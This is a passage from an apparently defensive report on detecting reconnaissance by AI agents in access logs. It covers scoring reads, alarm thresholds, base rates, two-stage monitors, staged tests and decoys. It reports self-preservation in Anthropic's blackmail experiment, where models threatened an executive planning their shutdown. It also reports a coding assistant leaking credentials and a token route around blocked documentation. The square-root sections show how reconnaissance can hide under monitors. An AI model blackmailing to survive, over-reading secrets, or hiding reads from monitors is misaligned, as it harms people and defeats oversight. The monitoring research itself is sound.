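Defenders can also rerun the session several times and count how often the agent opens each item. If it opens the tax table in 19 of 20 reruns, the task probably calls for it. If the agent opened the staff directory in the original session but in none of the reruns, that read needs another explanation.

Twenty reruns may not be enough to show that a read is innocent. If the agent opens a file for innocent reasons in 14% of sessions, there is still about a 5% chance that none of the 20 reruns will open it. For a file opened in only 1% of sessions, a defender would need about 300 reruns to keep the chance of missing it at 5%. That many reruns is practical for one serious case but not for every session.

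Rerunning a task shows which reads are usual for that exact task. This is a much closer comparison than a peer group, but it doesn't show whether the task needed a particular read. Withholding the item is a better test of need. If the agent completes a billing fix correctly without the staff directory, the fix did not require the directory. However, a read that the task didn't require may still belong to it, because a sensible search includes places that turn out not to contain the answer.

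Rerunning a request to judge its individual reads is also a proposal. TraceAegis learned from many different requests and did not rerun the same request to find out which files the task required.

### A billing error and 140 reads

Suppose an agent receives this assignment: "Some customers are paying sales tax twice when they renew. Find the cause and fix it." It makes 140 reads and produces a fix that passes the tests. The numbers here are invented.

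Of the 140 reads, 121 trace back to the request, starting with the complaint and the renewal code and continuing through the files that code depends on. Another 17 have no such link but are reasonable exploration, such as reading a neighbouring discount module and the notes on last year's tax change. The remaining two are reads of the finance department's staff directory and a page describing how the company monitors its agents.

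A second model estimates the probability that each of the 19 unlinked reads was unnecessary. The defenders also run the task 20 more times. They calculate each read's score as

score = probability that it was unnecessary × share of reruns that did not open it × weight

The weight is 1 for ordinary material and 3 for information about people or safeguards, because these concern the defenders most.

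| Read | Number | Probability unnecessary | Share of reruns that opened it | Weight | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linked to the request | 121 | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not used | 0 |
| Exploration | 17 | 0.1 each | 30% on average | 1 | 1.19 |
| Staff directory | 1 | 0.7 | 10% | 3 | 1.89 |
| Description of the monitoring system | 1 | 0.9 | 0% | 3 | 2.70 |
| Total | 140 | | | | 5.78 |

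This session goes to a reviewer because it scored more than 4. She first sees the two highest-scoring reads and the calls just before them. She finds nothing in the code that would explain why the agent read the directory, such as a comment saying "ask Priya before changing the rounding". She also considers whether the agent was looking for the billing system's own audit trail and opened the wrong page. That is less likely because the agent had just searched for "agent activity logging", though the search doesn't show why it wanted that information.

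She records the two reads as unexplained and does not call them reconnaissance. A colleague checks the fix line by line before it goes live. She asks the billing manager whether anyone gave the agent a second instruction, checks whether it saved any notes, and searches its other sessions for the same two subjects. She also removes the monitoring page from the account's permissions, because no billing task should need it. If the same two reads appear in a session about something unrelated, she will reopen the case.

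The score helped her find two reads out of 140, but she could not determine their purpose from it. It was also zero for all 121 linked reads, regardless of their content, so it would not flag harmful knowledge in files that the agent had to open anyway.

### Broad assignments, exploration and shared habits

The same reads can stop raising an alarm if the assignment changes. If the request had been "Review how billing works and suggest improvements", the second model might reasonably have assigned probabilities of 0.2 to the directory and 0.3 to the monitoring page, since improving billing could involve talking to the people who run it and understanding how the company checks it. Their scores would fall to 0.54 and 0.90, and the session's total to 2.63. A relevance test is of little use for an assignment that broad.

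Defenders can effectively narrow the request afterwards by asking the responsible person which areas she expected the agent to cover. Asking before the session starts is better, because what the agent finds can't influence her answer. For long assignments, the agent could also propose a reading plan for her approval and ask again before going outside it, though it won't save her much time if it has to ask too often.

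Exploration can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. A fault with an obscure cause might take 170 exploratory reads to find. At the same average score as before, those reads would total 11.9, nearly three times the review threshold, even though none of them was suspicious. Dividing the total by the number of reads would fix this but would hide the two reads that mattered in the billing session. It is more useful to show the reviewer the highest individual scores alongside the total. Penalising exploration would also make the agent's work worse, because an agent that stops at the first plausible cause will sometimes fix the wrong thing.

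Reruns, like peer groups, can also hide a habit that every copy of a model shares. Suppose the model tends to look up how it is monitored whatever the task, and 17 of the 20 reruns open the monitoring page. The score for that page falls from 2.70 to about 0.41, and the session's total falls to 3.49. The session no longer raises an alarm because the behaviour is widespread, even though widespread behaviour of this kind ought to worry the company more. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in hospitals, where illicit users made one another look normal as their number grew.

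Running the task on a model from another developer can expose such a habit. If the other model fixes the fault without opening the monitoring page, the task probably doesn't explain the read. Models trained on similar material may share some habits, though, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. A model used as a judge could also have the same blind spot, particularly if it is another copy of the agent. A simple safeguard is to let reruns lower the scores of ordinary files but never those of pages about approvals, credentials or monitoring.

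### The NordLayer case

The security vendor NordLayer described a coding assistant whose reads would have been hard to judge with most of these tests. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked the assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to an access token for GitLab, a service for storing and reviewing code. The token was in a configuration file that also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

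In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service. It then found a fresh copy of the project without the file, and retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share and often include passwords. This exposed more credentials. Afterwards the assistant acknowledged that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

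Reading the file belonged to the task, because the instructions sent the assistant there, but the assistant needed only one token and read everything else in the file too. In a log that records only file names, all ten reads would look justified. The hospital rule about repeat accesses would excuse the last nine because the first was justified, and reruns would probably show that opening the whole file was normal. An access log can reveal the excess only if it records how much each read returned or which values the file contained.

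The known facts fit careless over-reading better than reconnaissance. The assistant had a legitimate reason to look in the file. When the file was missing, its wider search was plausibly for the same token. TechRadar does not report that the assistant used the other credentials, checked what they could open, or returned to them during unrelated work, any of which would have suggested a separate purpose. The assistant's admission is weaker evidence, since a model's account of its own behaviour can be unreliable in either direction.

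The leak was no less serious for being careless, because production passwords still left the company. Defenders should therefore treat excessive access as a separate problem with a different remedy. Replacing the passwords and moving them to a vault that returns one named value at a time would have prevented most of this case. It would also make later reads easier to judge, because the log would show a request for the human resources token as a separate choice.

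NordLayer's other case shows that a relevant read can still be forbidden. An employee wanted an assistant to retrieve pages from the company's internal documentation, but the official connection appeared to block them. The employee asked whether a new access token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The task required those pages, so the reads would have passed a relevance test. The problem was the route, which defenders could have found by comparing the documentation system's log with the gateway's.

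Both accounts come from a vendor whose monitoring product found the incidents, and neither shows how often agents read too much. Developers are better placed to measure that. They could report the figure in the system card they publish with a new model, which describes how they tested it. To be useful to defenders, the card would have to give the number and type of sessions examined and count over-reading separately from deliberate searches outside the task.

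## Setting the alarm threshold when reconnaissance is rare

The billing session went to a reviewer because it scored above 4, but the company could have set the threshold at 3 or 6. The right threshold depends partly on how rare reconnaissance by agents is, which nobody knows.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives precision, the share of alarms that are true cases. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

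precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are reconnaissance and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are innocent and raise one.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and one of them is reconnaissance. Suppose also that its detector has ELICIT's detection rate of .84 and false-positive rate of .015, though Maloof and Stephens measured these on employees' working days, not agents' sessions. Each day, about 1,500 innocent sessions would raise an alarm, along with an average of 0.84 true cases. The precision would be about 0.06%, so a reviewer would read nearly 1,800 alarms for each true one.

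Improving the detection rate barely raises precision. At ELICIT's false-positive rate, even a detector that caught every case would have a precision of only 0.07%. To reach 10% precision at ELICIT's detection rate, the company could have no more than 7.6 false alarms a day. That requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0076%, roughly 200 times lower than ELICIT's.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if 1 session in 100,000 is reconnaissance | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is |
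|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5% | 1,500 | 0.06% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.8% | 46% |
| 0.0076% | 7.6 | 10% | 92% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 46% | 99% |

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such probabilities, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a perfect detection rate gives a precision of 66%, and a detection rate of 70% still gives 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision is at best about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on an intrusion detection system is how well it suppresses false alarms. In the published tests he reviewed, every anomaly detector had a false-positive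 rate at least ten times too high for his example.

His calculation also depends on what counts as one case. He grouped ten log records into one event, and an agent's owner similarly has to choose whether to count tool calls or whole sessions. A false-positive rate of 1.5% per call is much worse than 1.5% per session. If a session has 50 calls and the errors are independent, about 53% of innocent sessions would contain at least one false alarm.

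Tests with many true cases hide this problem, which is why *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) considers a benchmark's F1 score a poor guide to how a monitor will do in deployment. For example, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, tested language models on 75 staged scenarios of log-in behaviour, and the best model classified 89.3% of them correctly. The published rates imply that 51 scenarios were anomalous and that the model raised two false alarms on the other 24, which gives a precision of 96%. If only one scenario in 100,000 were anomalous, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.01%.

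*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) used a more realistic mix of 4 threats in 385 synthetic log messages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o caught all four threats in each of three runs. But Sonnet also flagged about 10% of the innocent messages and GPT-4o about 44%, so on average only 9% of the messages Sonnet flagged and 2% of those GPT-4o flagged were threats. Threats were still about a thousand times more common in this test than reconnaissance is in the example.

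### Starting from the reviewers' time

A company that doesn't know its base rate can still choose a threshold based on how many alarms its staff can read. If they can read 50 a day and there are 100,000 sessions a day, the false-positive rate must be no higher than 0.05%. The company scores a large sample of innocent sessions and sets the threshold so that only 1 in 2,000 exceeds it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* sets thresholds this way, which requires no examples of misuse. If true cases are rare enough, the company can use ordinary logs as the innocent sample.

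Some detectors can't meet such a budget at any threshold. Suppose a language model scores sessions from 0 to 10 and gives the top score to 1 innocent session in 500. Even if the company reviews only sessions that score 10, it will get 200 false alarms a day. A finer scale helps only if the extra steps reflect real differences between sessions.

A threshold chosen this way keeps the workload manageable but may make the detector useless. ELICIT's detection rate was 84% at a false-positive rate of 1.5%. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, its detection rate would be the same or lower, and we can't tell how much lower from the area under its ROC curve.

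### Adding a second stage

Running a lightweight filter first and then reviewing what it flags more closely, as Google Cloud's system does, can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose the first stage has ELICIT's rates, and a second stage, tested separately, catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sessions. If the two stages make mistakes independently, their rates multiply, giving a combined detection rate of about 76% and a false-positive rate of 0.015%, or 15 false alarms a day.

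The two stages' mistakes probably won't be independent, because innocent sessions that the first stage wrongly flags are often hard for the second to classify too. For example, both might flag an agent investigating a fault across several departments. Suppose the second stage would wrongly flag 1% of all innocent sessions, or 1,000 out of 100,000. If 300 of those are among the 1,500 innocent sessions that the first stage flagged, the second stage wrongly flags 20% of the innocent sessions it receives, not 1%.

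| Arrangement | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision | Review time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage only | 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.06% | 250 hours |
| Two stages, independent mistakes | 15 | 0.76 | 4.8% | 2.6 hours |
| Two stages, shared mistakes | 300 | 0.76 | 0.25% | 50 hours |

A company should therefore measure the second stage's performance on sessions the first has already flagged. It can also reduce shared mistakes by giving the stages different evidence. The first might count the unfamiliar folders an agent opened, while the second compares what the agent read with its assigned task.

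The filter also drops some true cases before they reach the second stage. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss in a system that Uber uses to monitor its employees' AI agents. A quick language-model check clears sessions that look plainly harmless, and a slower model investigates the rest with access to tools' source code, known attack methods and company policies. On a benchmark of 42 malicious and 260 innocent tasks, the two-stage system caught 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. Without the quick check, it caught 81% and raised two false alarms, and the cost per task rose from 2.4 to 3.1 cents. The difference in false alarms could easily be due to chance. The quick check lowered detection by 14 percentage points even though it was supposed to forward anything doubtful to the slower model.

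Sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the second stage would rarely catch reconnaissance. The first stage in the example misses 0.16 cases a day, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions would include one of them about once every 20 months. Such samples are more useful for learning what kinds of session the first stage drops.

Another option is to have the later stage rank alarms without deleting any. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) does this and leaves the monitor's original decisions in force, so a reviewer who has time can still check alarms that look false.

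### Figures from deployed monitors

When Li and colleagues published their results, ADR had been running at Uber for more than ten months and was processing over 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be true positives and 49% to be false positives. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them. Many false alarms came from complicated but innocent sessions, such as work on large codebases.

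A precision of 34% is far higher than any in the ELICIT example, but the most common true positive was an exposed password or other credential, which happens relatively often. Other kinds of attack were exceedingly rare. ADR also reads the agents' prompts and written reasoning, so its results don't show what a detector could do with access logs alone. The percentages also don't give a false-positive rate, which would require the number of alerts as well.

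Figures from AI developers cover many more sessions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about monitoring the agents they use internally. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of these after software filters and summarises them. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions went to further review.

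Neither company's figures show how many alerts were correct. Anthropic's flag rate puts a rough ceiling on its false-positive rate, because nearly all the transcripts are presumably innocent. That ceiling is about a tenth of ELICIT's rate. But if 1 transcript in 100,000 contained reconnaissance and the monitors caught 84% of cases, only 0.4% to 0.8% of the flags would be true. People reviewing fifty randomly chosen flags a week would then see a true one less than once every two weeks. Anthropic doesn't choose flags at random, so the share of true flags its reviewers see depends heavily on the automated filtering beforehand. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has not extensively evaluated either the summarising or the human review.

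### Evidence from many copies

When the 100,000 sessions all run on one model, defenders don't have to catch any particular one of them. A single confirmed case would be a reason to examine every copy. If each session has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reconnaissance and the detector catches 84% of cases, the chance of at least one true alarm in n sessions is

1 − (1 − 0.84/100,000)ⁿ

This is about 57% after one day and 98% after five.

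But by the fifth day the company also has about 7,500 false alarms, and the calculation is useful only if reviewers recognise a true one. If they can read only 50 of each day's 1,500 alarms, chosen at random, they have a 13% chance of even opening a true one within five days. They would need about 150 days to reach 98%.

The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent. Suppose the model looks for approval limits only when it sees a certain quarterly report, so that a quarter's 90 cases all occur on one day. The average is still one a day, but a randomly chosen five-day period has only about a 6% chance of including any. Detection may not be independent across sessions either. If the detector always catches 84% of the ways a model might do reconnaissance and never catches the rest, and the model always uses one of the missed ways, the detector will miss all of its reconnaissance,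 however many sessions it runs. The calculation also assumes that the model's tendency to do reconnaissance stays constant. An update can change that tendency and make earlier sessions a poor guide to later ones.

Pooling alarms can reveal a more common tendency towards reconnaissance even if nobody recognises a single true alarm. With an average of 1,500 false alarms a day, the daily total would typically vary by about 38 by chance, so one extra alarm would not stand out. But if a new model version did reconnaissance in 1 session in 1,000, it would add about 84 alarms a day, and over five days the total would be nearly five standard deviations above normal. Defenders would then have to find out whether the new version was doing reconnaissance or had started opening more files for innocent reasons.

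### Staged cases and the rule of three

Companies can estimate the detection rate by adding staged cases to real logs, as ELICIT's red team did. To stage a case, a tester could give an agent a secret second assignment in a copy of the company's systems, then insert the resulting records into a normal day's log, with account names and times changed to match. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of the staged sessions, counts how many raised an alarm, and afterwards removes their records from the log.

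The test should include the human reviewers, because a real case is still missed if a reviewer dismisses the alarm. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how many deliberately planted flaws get past both the monitors and the people. Their precedents are US airport security, which projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the testers already know. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and his co-authors work, has tested monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but nobody has published a similar test of the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate detection, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

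A few staged cases give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. ELICIT's 16 detections in 19 days are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 97%, even if the days were independent. With 100 independent staged cases, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points.

Estimating the false-positive rate is easier because innocent sessions are plentiful, though someone has to check the flagged ones. Staged cases can't be used to estimate the base rate. To estimate it, defenders would have to examine ordinary sessions at random, and they will usually find no reconnaissance.

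By the rule of three, an event that never appears in n independent sessions could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, the upper limit with 95% confidence. If the event has probability p in each session, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n.

Suppose careful reviewers examine 300 random sessions and find no reconnaissance. The rate could still be as high as 1%, which would be 1,000 sessions a day in the example. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the sample had only a 0.3% chance of containing a case. To show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 sessions without a case. If they recognise only 84% of cases, they would need about 357,000.

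The same reasoning applies to published tests with no errors. 3/n is too inaccurate with very few trials, so the limit for four trials below comes from the exact formula.

| Test | Errors observed | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---:|
| ADR's benchmark (Li and colleagues) | 0 false alarms in 260 innocent tasks | 1.2% |
| *Parallax* (2026), default setting | 0 of 50 legitimate actions blocked | 6% |
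| Language models reading logs (Gelman and colleagues) | 0 of 4 threats missed | 53% |

ADR raised no false alarms on innocent tasks, but this does not rule out a false-positive rate close to ELICIT's. A rate of 1.2% would mean about 1,200 false alarms in 100,000 sessions. A detector would have to process about 40,000 innocent sessions without a false alarm to demonstrate the 0.0076% rate needed for 10% precision. Running the language models three times on the same four threats also does not provide twelve independent trials.

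### What the mistakes cost

An alarm with low precision can still be worth using. Suppose each review costs $15, and reviewing a true case prevents the harm half the time. Reviewing 1,500 alarms a day then costs $22,500 a day. This is worthwhile if an average case of reconnaissance would otherwise lead to losses of more than about $54,000. The average should include cases that would have led to no loss, which may be most of them. It could still be high if a few cases would have led to the theft of production passwords or a large fraudulent payment.

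The assumption that reviewers would stop half of the cases is weak. After hundreds of false alarms, they may start closing alerts without reading them properly. If they stopped only one case in ten, the break-even loss would rise to about $270,000. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. At Uber, however, analysts were still classifying alerts when 49% of them were false.

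True alarms can also overwhelm reviewers. ADR found so many exposed credentials that people could not check all the alerts, so Uber added a simple filter that looks for credentials in prompts and blocks them before they reach the agent. Li and colleagues report that 206 of the 212 credentials it detected were real, a precision of 97.2%. The filter worked because many credentials have a recognisable format. Reconnaissance has no such format, so defenders can't remove it from the queue as easily.

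A false alarm that stops the agent is more disruptive than one that asks a person to look, because it interrupts someone's work. *Parallax* tested a system that checks an agent's actions before they happen. Its strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, including writing files and sending emails. The default setting's rate of blocking legitimate actions could be as high as 6%. If that rate applied independently to each call, about 95% of sessions with 50 legitimate calls would have at least one blocked. A company could therefore set one threshold for review and a much higher one for stopping the agent, with a lower stopping threshold for sessions that can make payments or change permissions.

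An organization could also wait for more evidence before responding to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that when intruders are rare, acting on every alarm is too costly, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes policies that set a waiting time before responding. In the example, suppose the 100,000 sessions come from 10,000 agent accounts with ten sessions each, and a reviewer looks only at accounts with at least two alarms in a day. If false alarms are independent, she would check roughly 90 accounts instead of 1,500 sessions. But she would miss an agent that learned everything it needed in one session, and waiting for a second alarm would give any other agent more time to act.

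## How much reconnaissance ordinary reading can hide

An agent can do reconnaissance and normal work in the same session. The calculations so far assumed that each session was entirely one or the other, and ELICIT's red team kept its spying apart from normal work. But an agent could draft a good renewal letter and, while doing so, learn a fact it wants for another purpose. How much a detector can see then depends mainly on where the organisation keeps that fact.

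| Where the fact is | Example in the cleaning-contract task | Trace in the access log |
|---|---|---|
| Required material | Approval limits in the purchasing policy | None beyond the normal read |
| Occasional material | Guidance on payment approvals, which some letters call for | More reads of this kind than usual |
| Unused material | The security team's rota | A read that no such task makes |

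### When the task itself supplies the fact

In Anthropic's "Agentic misalignment" experiment of June 2025, 16 models from several developers played Alex, an assistant that oversees email at a fictional company. Alex could read all the company's mail and send messages without approval. The emails showed that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut Alex down and replace it that day. They also included a short exchange in which a woman told Kyle she had found his tie under her bed, and he angrily told her never to write to his work address about such things. A model that connected the shutdown plan with this exchange could blackmail him.

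Many of the models attempted blackmail. In one version, the models also had an instruction to serve American interests, which conflicted with the company's new direction. In that version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of 100 runs each, GPT-4.1 in 80%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none. In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals, none of the models attempted blackmail, although they still had the sensitive personal information.

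That control version is the most informative part for access logs. In the main experiments, Anthropic supplied the emails as text, so the models did not choose what to read. A log would show the same mail delivery in conditions that nearly always led to blackmail and in conditions that never did. Any rule based on those entries would flag runs from both equally often, so its detection rate would equal its false-positive rate. A better baseline would not help, because the reads are the same.

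An earlier demonstration produced something closer to an access log. Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a simulated email program with screenshots and mouse clicks, and it found the exchange about the tie after reading about its own shutdown. Its job was to process all the mail, so it would have opened the exchange anyway, but a detector might treat that order as suspicious.

The blackmail rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in an office. Anthropic refined the prompts on two of its own models to make misbehaviour more likely, and closed off alternatives by implying, for instance, that the chief executive was unreachable. It also placed the important facts close together, which may have made the models more likely to use them. Anthropic knew of no real cases, and all 16 models are now old. It published its code, so others can repeat the experiment with newer models and more realistic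 inboxes. The point about logs doesn't depend on the rates, because it requires only that a model can learn a damaging fact from mail it has to process.

Ordinary tools make this situation more common by returning more data than the task needs. *AgentRaft* (2026) examined 6,675 tools and classified 65% of the data fields they transmitted as redundant or sensitive. If an agent needs one email address but a staff lookup returns the whole personnel record, the agent also gets the home address from a read that the task required.

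Defenders can change what the task requires the agent to read. Anthropic suggests comparing the information a model can access with the need-to-know of the people it deals with. If the company moved its approval limits from the purchasing policy to a separate page, an agent addressing a letter would no longer receive them automatically, and opening that page would create its own log entry. Where defenders can't separate the material, they have to monitor what the agent does afterwards, for example through a record of outgoing mail, where Alex's threats would appear.

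### Extra reads among normal ones

Counting is more useful for occasional material. Suppose the office assistant makes n reads, and p is the share of its normal reads that concern payment approvals. A fraction m of all its reads serve reconnaissance, and a share q of those concern approvals. The log is then a mixture, in which the overall share of approval reads is

(1 − m)p + mq

Compared with normal work, the log has an excess of nm(q − p) approval reads. Even without any reconnaissance, the count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)) if reads are independent. For the excess to reach three standard deviations,

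nm(q − p) = 3√(np(1 − p))

If 1% of reads normally concern approvals, defenders expect 100 such reads in a log of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 10, so three standard deviations is about 30 extra reads. In a log of 1,000,000 reads, they expect 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100, so three standard deviations is about 300 extra reads. A log 100 times longer can therefore hide only about 10 times as many extra reads, and their share of all reads falls from 0.3% to 0.03%.

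The other two rows of the table are the extremes of this formula. If reconnaissance produces the same reads as the task, q = p for every category and the excess is zero however long the log is. If normal work never uses the material, p is zero, so there is no chance variation and a single read stands out.

Three standard deviations is only a convenient threshold. An alarm set there would fire in about 0.13% of periods without reconnaissance. It would catch 10 extra reads 2% of the time, 30 extra reads 50% of the time, and 40 extra reads 84% of the time.

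Those numbers are large compared with what an agent might need. A plan that requires a dozen local facts might take a dozen reads, which is 1.2 standard deviations in a log of 10,000 reads. But in a single session of 50 reads, the expected number of approval reads is 0.5, so 12 would be extraordinary. Defenders should therefore count such reads over single sessions and days as well as longer periods.

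Narrower categories also make reconnaissance easier to detect. If 0.01% of 1,000,000 reads are of the page on approval limits, 30 extra reads of that page reach three standard deviations, compared with 300 for the whole subject of approvals. But defenders who divide the company's files into 1,000 narrow categories can expect one or two false alarms each period by chance, so they need a higher threshold for each category.

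### The square-root law

The theory of covert communication has a similar result. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) considered a sender, Alice, who transmits to Bob over a noisy channel while a warden, Willie, listens through his own noise and tries to tell whether she is transmitting. They proved that Alice can send on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel while Willie does little better than guessing. If she tries to send more, then as n grows, either Willie detects her almost certainly or Bob can't read the message reliably.

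Let α be the probability that Willie raises a false alarm and β the probability that he misses a transmission. If he guesses, α + β = 1. The proof that √n bits can stay hidden goes roughly like this:

1. Willie's best possible test has α + β = 1 − V. Here V is the total variation distance between what he observes with and without a transmission. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.
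2. V is at most √(nD/2), where D is the relative entropy of one observation, another measure of how different the two distributions are.
3. For a weak signal, D is roughly proportional to the square of the signal's power. The bound on V is therefore proportional to the power times √n.
4. To keep that bound constant, Alice has to reduce her power in proportion to 1/√n. Over n uses, she can then send about n × 1/√n = √n bits.

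In an access log, the fraction m corresponds to Alice's power. Because m has to shrink as 1/√n, the number of hidden reads, nm, grows as √n. That is why the figure rose from 30 to 300 when the log became a hundred times longer. For 10 extra approval reads in 10,000, the best possible test of the count has α + β of about 0.62, not much better than guessing. For 30 extra, the sum falls to about 0.13.

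Bash and colleagues relate their theorem to an older square-root law in steganography, the hiding of messages in images and other files. That law concerns how many of a file's n symbols someone can change without detection, so it fits a log of separate entries more closely than their theorem does.

*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) extends the law to channels with a finite set of symbols, provided that what the watcher sees when nothing is sent is not a mixture of what he sees when other symbols are sent. Without that condition, a transmission could look exactly like silence, and the watcher could not detect it however long he listened. Likewise, a defender cannot detect reconnaissance from reads that the task requires anyway.

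The law explains why a longer log helps defenders, but it doesn't estimate how much an agent could learn without being detected. Alice and Bob share a secret codebook and choose their signals optimally, whereas an agent has to read whatever documents contain the facts. Reads also differ in value, since one page may contain five useful facts and another none.

### When normal reading varies

The calculation assumed that exactly 1% of normal reads concern approvals. Suppose instead that this share varies from one period to the next with a standard deviation of a tenth of its value, so that it is usually between 0.9% and 1.1%. The standard deviation of the count becomes

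√(np(1 − p) + (0.1np)²)

| Total reads | Normal share | Extra reads at three standard deviations, fixed share | Extra reads at three standard deviations, share varying by 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 1% | 30 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 30 | 42 |

For the longer log, the unstable baseline hides ten times as much. In a long log, nearly all of the standard deviation comes from the varying share, which contributes 0.1np. That amount grows in proportion to n, so the hidden excess never falls below about 0.3% of reads, no matter how many entries defenders collect. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites proofs of a similar result for covert communication. When the watcher is uncertain about the noise level, a sender can maintain a positive rate instead of one that shrinks towards zero.

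A variation of 10% is not a pessimistic assumption for agents. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents take in sensitive data that a benign task does not require. In each of their 1,182 synthetic cases, from fields such as healthcare and finance, a minimum set of data was enough to finish the task. For example, an agent might need two laboratory results and be able to request either those two fields or the patient's whole record. Ten models took in unnecessary sensitive data in 7% to 52% of cases.

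That rate also fell between model versions, from 28% for GPT-4.1 to 21% for GPT-5.1 (a relative drop of about a quarter) and from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 48% for Sonnet 4.5 (about 7%). These are shares of specially designed test cases, not of an office agent's reads, so they can't be put directly into the formula. But they suggest that replacing a model could move the baseline by as much as the calculation assumed.

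Temporary faults could also change how broadly an agent reads. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents choose tools with more privileges than the task needs, and that some switch to such tools after a temporary failure. A server that times out for an afternoon might therefore cause a burst of unusually broad reads even though nobody's purpose has changed.

One remedy is to compare agents over the same period. If a tax deadline or a server fault raises the number of approval reads for every copy of the office assistant, the change largely cancels out when defenders compare one copy with the rest. The figure for 10,000 reads would then return to roughly 30. This works only if no more than a few copies are doing reconnaissance.

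### Files that no task needs

If legitimate tasks never open a file, one read of it is enough for an alarm, however many ordinary reads occur elsewhere. But it is hard to establish from a log that legitimate tasks never open the file. By the rule of three, even if none of 100,000 innocent sessions opened it, the true rate at which innocent sessions open it could be 3 in 100,000.

Defenders can plant a decoy file, record or credential that they know no task was meant to need, so they don't have to infer what tasks need entirely from past sessions. In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues proposed decoys as a defence against insiders who steal and use sensitive information.

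A decoy can be useful even if it misses most reconnaissance, as long as ordinary work rarely leads to it. In the earlier example, one of 100,000 sessions a day is reconnaissance. If a decoy catches 30% of such cases and one innocent session in a million touches it, it produces 0.3 true alarms and 0.1 false ones a day. Its precision is then 75%, compared with 0.06% at ELICIT's rates. If one innocent session in 1,000 touches it, there are 100 false alarms a day and precision falls to 0.3%.

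### Tests of decoys on people

In *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, Ben Salem (2012) measured decoy alarms set off by normal use and by intruders. In one study, 52 students planted between 10 and 40 decoys on their own computers and used them normally for about a week. In the other, 40 students played intruders on a computer with the same numbers of decoys.

| Decoys on the computer | Accidental touches by 13 owners in a week | Touches by 10 intruders |
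|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2 | 56 |
| 20 | 6 | 71 |
| 30 | 9 | 90 |
| 40 | 24 | 96 |

Going from 30 decoys to 40 nearly tripled the accidental touches but increased the intruders' touches by only 7%. But with 10 decoys, detecting an intruder took 3.6 minutes on average, compared with 1.6 minutes or less with more decoys. Ben Salem considered 20 the best compromise.

The masquerade detector may have been detecting unfamiliarity with the computer more than a hostile purpose. A further comparison, with 30 decoys on the computer and ten students in each of the masquerade study's three scenarios, helps separate the two. Students in the malicious scenario touched nine decoys on average, those in the benign scenario almost none, and those in the neutral scenario none. Every student was a stranger to the computer, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the difference. The groups were small, but this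 is better evidence than the search profiles that a sign can depend on purpose.

The location of the decoys also mattered. A decoy in one location attracted 28 intruders, and owners who put a decoy there never touched it by accident. Nine of the 40 decoys attracted no intruders. The owners knew which files were decoys, but their software did not distinguish them from other files. Decoys in the downloads folder caused the most false alarms, followed by those in the music folder, probably because media players scanned the music folder for new songs.

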